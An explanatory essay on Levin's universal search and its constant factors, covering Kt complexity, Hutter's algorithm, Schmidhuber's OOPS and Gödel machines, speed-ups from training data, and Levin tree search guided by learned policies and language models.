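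Aaronson was writing days after AI systems had settled the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It concerns the *permanent* of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. A computer can find determinants quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof that computing the permanent takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. OpenAI published a proof at almost the same time. The result shows that arithmetic circuits can't compute the permanent quickly, but P versus NP is about all programs.

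Another result from 2026 illustrates relative optimality. Many researchers had relied on the *exponential-time hypothesis*, which states that every algorithm for satisfiability with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI disproved it in October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's time as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. This exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c > 0 the time is below 2^(cn) for large enough n.

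Levin's theorem applies to this algorithm, so Levin search has had the same growth rate on satisfiable formulas of this kind since Levin invented it, although nobody knew. The new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, for which the best known methods still take roughly 2^n steps. Levin search may be faster than that, but only if a faster program exists.

The guarantee could be valuable even if P ≠ NP, because, as Fortnow notes, some programs could still work well on the problems we care about. Levin's bound holds for each x separately, so it covers programs that are fast on some formulas and extremely slow on others. If a solver quickly handles the formulas that arise in chip design, Levin search is at most a constant factor slower on those formulas, however hard satisfiability is in general.

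### Single questions

Being within a constant factor of the fastest program is meaningful only if there are infinitely many instances. For a single question, some program just prints the answer. If the question is whether White can force a win in chess, either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is right, and both take hardly any time. The same applies to any finite set of questions, because a program can contain a table of all the answers. Any method that always finishes with the right answer is then within some constant factor of the fastest program, so the comparison can't distinguish fast methods from slow ones.

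This matters because many important problems are single questions. According to Basu and Sabin, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that was found with the help of the AI model Claude. A program that prints this proof is one of the bit strings that Levin search would have tried in 1973. If that program is a million bits long, the corresponding slowdown is a factor of 2^1,000,000. Unless a much shorter program also produces a proof in a reasonable time, the guarantee is no better than trying all strings of that length.

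Levin's reply is Kt complexity, which makes the guarantee meaningful even for a single question. The search needs about a trillion steps to reach an answer with a Kt of 40, and about 10^60 steps for one with a Kt of 200.

However, the value of Kt depends on the universal machine. Another machine may add 20 bits to it, which makes the search about a million times longer, so a one-second search would take 12 days. We could design a machine on which a one-bit program prints the answer to our question, but we would need to know the answer first. The choice of machine changes the search time only by a constant factor over an infinite class of problems, but that factor can matter a great deal when we have a single question to answer.

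## Whether the constants make the result empty

Levin's and Hutter's guarantees hold for every problem they cover, but critics object that the constants make the running times too long for anyone to benefit. The strength of this objection depends on how large the constants are and whether they can be reduced.

### The constants in numbers

Suppose the best program for a problem is 100 bits long, about 12 characters of text, and needs a million steps to find and check an answer. Levin search may take 2^100 × 10^6 steps, or about 1.3 × 10^36. At 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, that would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

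This estimate is not overly pessimistic, because if no other program does better, the answer has a Kt complexity of about 120 and the search can't reach it much sooner. Faster computers hardly help, since a machine that is 1,000 times faster only makes up for 10 bits of program length. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* estimates that a computer as heavy as the sun, working as fast as physics seems to allow, might find within a minute a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. A 300-bit program with the same running time would take 2^100 times as long to find.

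Hutter's algorithm, M_p*, has no such factor, but it must first find a proof. If we take the unspecified constant in Hutter's formula for c_p to be 1, a proof of 1,000 bits gives

c_p = 40 × 2^1,001 × 1,000² ≈ 10^309 steps

A thousand bits is only 125 characters, and a formal proof that a matrix multiplication program is correct and fast would almost certainly be longer. Suppose we give M_p* the standard method, which takes about 2n³ steps. Even with a thousand-bit proof, a better method can save time only if the standard one would take more than 10^309 steps. The matrices would then need more than about 10^103 rows, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80.

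### What Schmidhuber and Hutter concede

Schmidhuber writes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe. He compares Levin search to the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final, who may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but is not comforted by that. In *The New AI*, he calls Levin's and Hutter's methods "academic exercises" which demonstrate that O() notation can be irrelevant in practice. In his 2006 history of AI, he says Hutter's algorithm is not quite the "holy grail" of computer science, because its additive constant may be huge. He also says people don't use universal solvers for everything because most real problems are so small that the constants outweigh any gain.

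Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and says his paper can be read as another warning about O() notation. He adds that people did not use Strassen's matrix multiplication method in practice either, because its constant factor was too large for matrices of ordinary size.

Both sides agree that the constants are enormous for a search that starts from nothing, but they can still disagree about whether the constants must stay that large.

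### Levin's argument from brains

Levin doubts that the constant factors must be enormous, though he writes that it is tempting to assume so because the theory ignores them completely. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Evolution can't have trained our ancestors on such problems, so he concludes that we must have quite efficient and quite universal guessing methods built in.

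Levin asks whether the constant has to be large, which is an open mathematical question. His example is the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that connected points always have different colours. All other inversion problems reduce to this one. Levin search is within a constant factor of every other algorithm for it, on any infinite set of networks that have such a colouring. For every algorithm, there may be another algorithm that is 10 times faster on infinitely many networks, or there may be a "perfect" algorithm that no other beats by a factor of 10, even on a subset. The number 10 is arbitrary, but the definition of time has to exclude fake speed-ups, such as packing more work into each step or leaving out the final check.

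The usual bound for Levin search can't be used to settle whether the constants make the result empty. It limits the slowdown to a factor of 10 only relative to programs that get at least a tenth of the running time, and at most ten programs can get that share.

Levin also points out that each bit the universal machine wastes in encoding a program doubles the search time. Four wasted bits make the search 16 times as long, so the machine would have to be extremely economical. Levin suspects that our brains contain such a machine, because people largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, but he admits that this is just a feeling.

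Brains show that a physical system with modest resources can solve some hard problems that are new to it. The 40 billion years therefore apply to searching in an arbitrary programming language without any experience, and other methods can be far faster. But brains don't show that a small constant is possible for every problem, as a universal guarantee would require. We know which theorems people have proved, but not how many short proofs they have missed. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove, and Levin describes such successes as the collective achievements of many minds. The calculation also leaves out the time the brain took to evolve.

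AI models that prove theorems are a similar example. In their case, we know that training on enormous amounts of text gave them one large head start.

### Shrinking the constant through experience

Levin search gives program p a share 2^-l(p) of the time, but we can use any probabilities P(p) that sum to at most 1. The slowdown is then a factor of 1/P(p). These probabilities are the searcher's bias. If we make a useful program 1,000 times as probable, the search finds it 1,000 times faster. Achille and Soatto credit Solomonoff with the idea that experience can supply a better bias. Even if a problem is new, its solution may reuse parts of earlier solutions, which shortens its description.

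Schmidhuber's standard for such searchers is *bias-optimality*. Given a total time T, a bias-optimal searcher finds a solution whenever some solution p takes at most P(p) × T to generate and test, where P(p) is the prior probability of p. An *n-bias-optimal* searcher may need n times as long. For example, if a solution has a prior probability of one in a thousand and takes one second to generate and test, a bias-optimal searcher succeeds within 1,000 seconds and an 8-bias-optimal one within 8,000.

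Unlike asymptotic optimality, bias-optimality has no hidden constants, but it takes the probabilities assigned to programs as given. If the bias gives the right program a probability of only 2^-100, a search of 40 billion years can be bias-optimal.

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), developed in 2002, was an early attempt to improve the bias automatically. It works through a series of tasks and stores each successful program. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs, which can call, copy or edit the stored ones. A program can also change the probabilities of its own next instructions.

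Schmidhuber tested OOPS on an ordinary PC. The first 30 tasks were to write k 1s followed by k 2s, for k from 1 to 30. For the first five, OOPS found longer and longer pieces of clumsy code. At the sixth, after about 0.3 days, it found a short recursive program that works for every k.

The next 30 tasks were Towers of Hanoi puzzles with up to 30 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or more than a billion for 30. OOPS found a general solution within two to three more days and finished all 60 tasks in about four days. Without the first 30 tasks, it didn't get past three disks in a week.

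The earlier solution helped because the Hanoi program begins with three instructions that make the earlier program's instructions more probable. Without that increase, the seven instructions that solve the puzzle had a combined probability of about 4.5 × 10^-14. The complete ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster and saved several years.

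Much of the bias came from Schmidhuber, though. He chose the tasks and their order, added instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, and raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He calculates that if he had allowed only the few instructions in the final solution, OOPS could have solved the puzzle with 10 disks in less than an hour, without solving easier tasks first. OOPS can't devise a helpful series of tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone. The experiment therefore shows only that experience can shrink the constant when somebody already knows which experience will help.

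Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposes a machine that can replace its own search procedure. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what is known about its environment. A utility function defines its goal and takes computing time into account. The machine rewrites part of its code, possibly including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is more useful than keeping the current code and continuing to search. It could therefore remove slowdowns that are built into Levin's and Hutter's algorithms. However, it can't use an improvement if it lacks the axioms, time or memory to prove that the improvement is useful. Until the first rewrite, it depends on its original proof searcher, a form of Levin search that tests short programs that generate proofs. This searcher can reach some long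 proofs much sooner than Hutter's process A, but the first useful proof may still take far too long.

### How much training data can help

Achille and Soatto calculate how much a universal solver can gain from past data. Let D be the training data and h the solution to a new task. The information they share, I(h:D), is the number of bits by which the shortest description of h shrinks if we already have D. Their theorem states that

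log₂ (greatest possible speed-up) = I(h:D)

Suppose the training data contain 30 bits of information about the 100-bit program in the example. Only 70 bits remain to be found, and the search time falls from 40 billion years to about 37 years. If the data contain 70 bits of information about the program, the search time falls to about a millisecond. This is the strongest reply to the objection about constants, because no improvement in hardware could have a comparable effect.

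The theorem gives the greatest possible speed-up but doesn't show how to train a model that achieves it. We also can't calculate the speed-up in advance, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description in general. If a task has nothing in common with the data, the speed-up is 1 and the original constant remains.

Achille and Soatto also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up from data is at most the length of the shortest program for the process that generates both the data and the new tasks. If that program has 20 bits, even unlimited data can make the search only about a million times faster, and the search in the example would still take about 38,000 years. They conclude that a solver benefits most from data whose source is complex, although theories of learning usually treat simplicity as an advantage.

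Achille and Soatto also warn that, with unlimited time, a solver can find every checkable answer by brute force without learning anything. A model with unlimited computing power could therefore score better and better on tests with less and less insight. They call such models "savants". They propose measuring success per unit of time or computation, since a solver that has to be fast must learn from its data. By this standard, a theorem that ignores constant factors leaves out most of what we mean by intelligence.

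### Levin tree search

The constants also shrink if we search only a small set of methods. With two candidates, as in Hutter's example of algorithms A and B, the factor is at most 2.

*Levin tree search*, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies Levin's idea to a tree of moves instead of all programs. A *policy*, usually a trained neural network, gives each possible move a probability. The probability of a node is the product of the probabilities of the moves that lead to it, and its cost is

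cost = depth / probability

The search always expands the node with the lowest cost next, generating the positions one move further on. Here depth replaces running time, and the policy's probability replaces 2^-l(p).

If c is the lowest ratio of depth to probability among the solutions, the search expands at most about c nodes before it reaches one. Every node it expands has a ratio of at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. The nodes at the ends of the explored branches have probabilities that sum to at most 1, so their depths sum to at most c. Every expanded node lies on one of these branches, so there can't be more than about c of them.

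The bound falls sharply as the policy improves. Suppose a puzzle has a solution in 10 moves. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 1/4, the bound is 10 × 4^10, or about 10 million expansions. If it gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the bound is about 29. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) reports a learned policy that solves Rubik's Cube in a few hundred expansions, although the puzzle has about 4 × 10^19 positions.

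The policy can also be a language model. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use trees in which each move is one step of written reasoning. At each node the model proposes up to three next steps, and the probabilities it gives them guide the search. They compared this with a depth-first search that follows the most promising step and turns back only at a dead end. For most tasks, the depth-first search also used part of its budget to have the model evaluate each step.

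One set of experiments compared Levin tree search with depth-first search on logic questions, block-stacking puzzles and sorting, using four small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of the 28 combinations of model and task and tied in the other seven. The largest gain was on 500 logic questions with Llama 3.1 8B, where Levin tree search produced a fully correct chain of reasoning for 70.4% and depth-first search for 49.0%. With the same model, Levin tree search solved only 6.5% of the longest block puzzles, and depth-first search solved none. A better search can't make up for a model that gives the right steps very low probabilities.

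This version also lacks a verifier. It stops at the first complete answer, and Pendurkar and Sharon checked the answers only afterwards, so their bound limits the time to reach an answer that may be wrong. The bound also covers only the steps that the model proposed, and those may not lead to a correct solution.

Long solutions are a problem for Levin tree search because the probabilities multiply. If each of 20 correct moves has a probability of 1/2, the whole solution has a probability of about one in a million, but each half has a probability of about one in a thousand. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a variant that starts a new search at every node and divides the time among these searches. One version gives more time to nodes that a learned model estimates to be closer to the goal.

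On BoulderDash, a game about collecting diamonds to open an exit, this version solved all 100 test levels with an average of 92 expansions. Ordinary Levin tree search solved 10, with an average of about 195,000. Part of the difference comes from training, because methods that fail to finish training learn little, as Tuero and colleagues note. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the new version needed more expansions than ordinary Levin tree search (2,627 compared with 1,914).

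These methods are practical because they search restricted spaces, such as the moves of one game or the reasoning steps that a language model proposes. Their bounds depend on the probability the policy gives to solutions in that space, and if every solution has probability zero, there is no bound. They lack Levin's guarantee, which compares the search with every program that solves the problem, including those that use faster methods outside the restricted space.

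We could restore the universal guarantee by spending 1% of the computing time on ordinary Levin search. The learned search would lose only 1% of its speed, and the combination would be at most 100 times slower than Levin search on any problem with checkable answers. For the 100-bit program, the combination would be guaranteed to find an answer within 4 trillion years.
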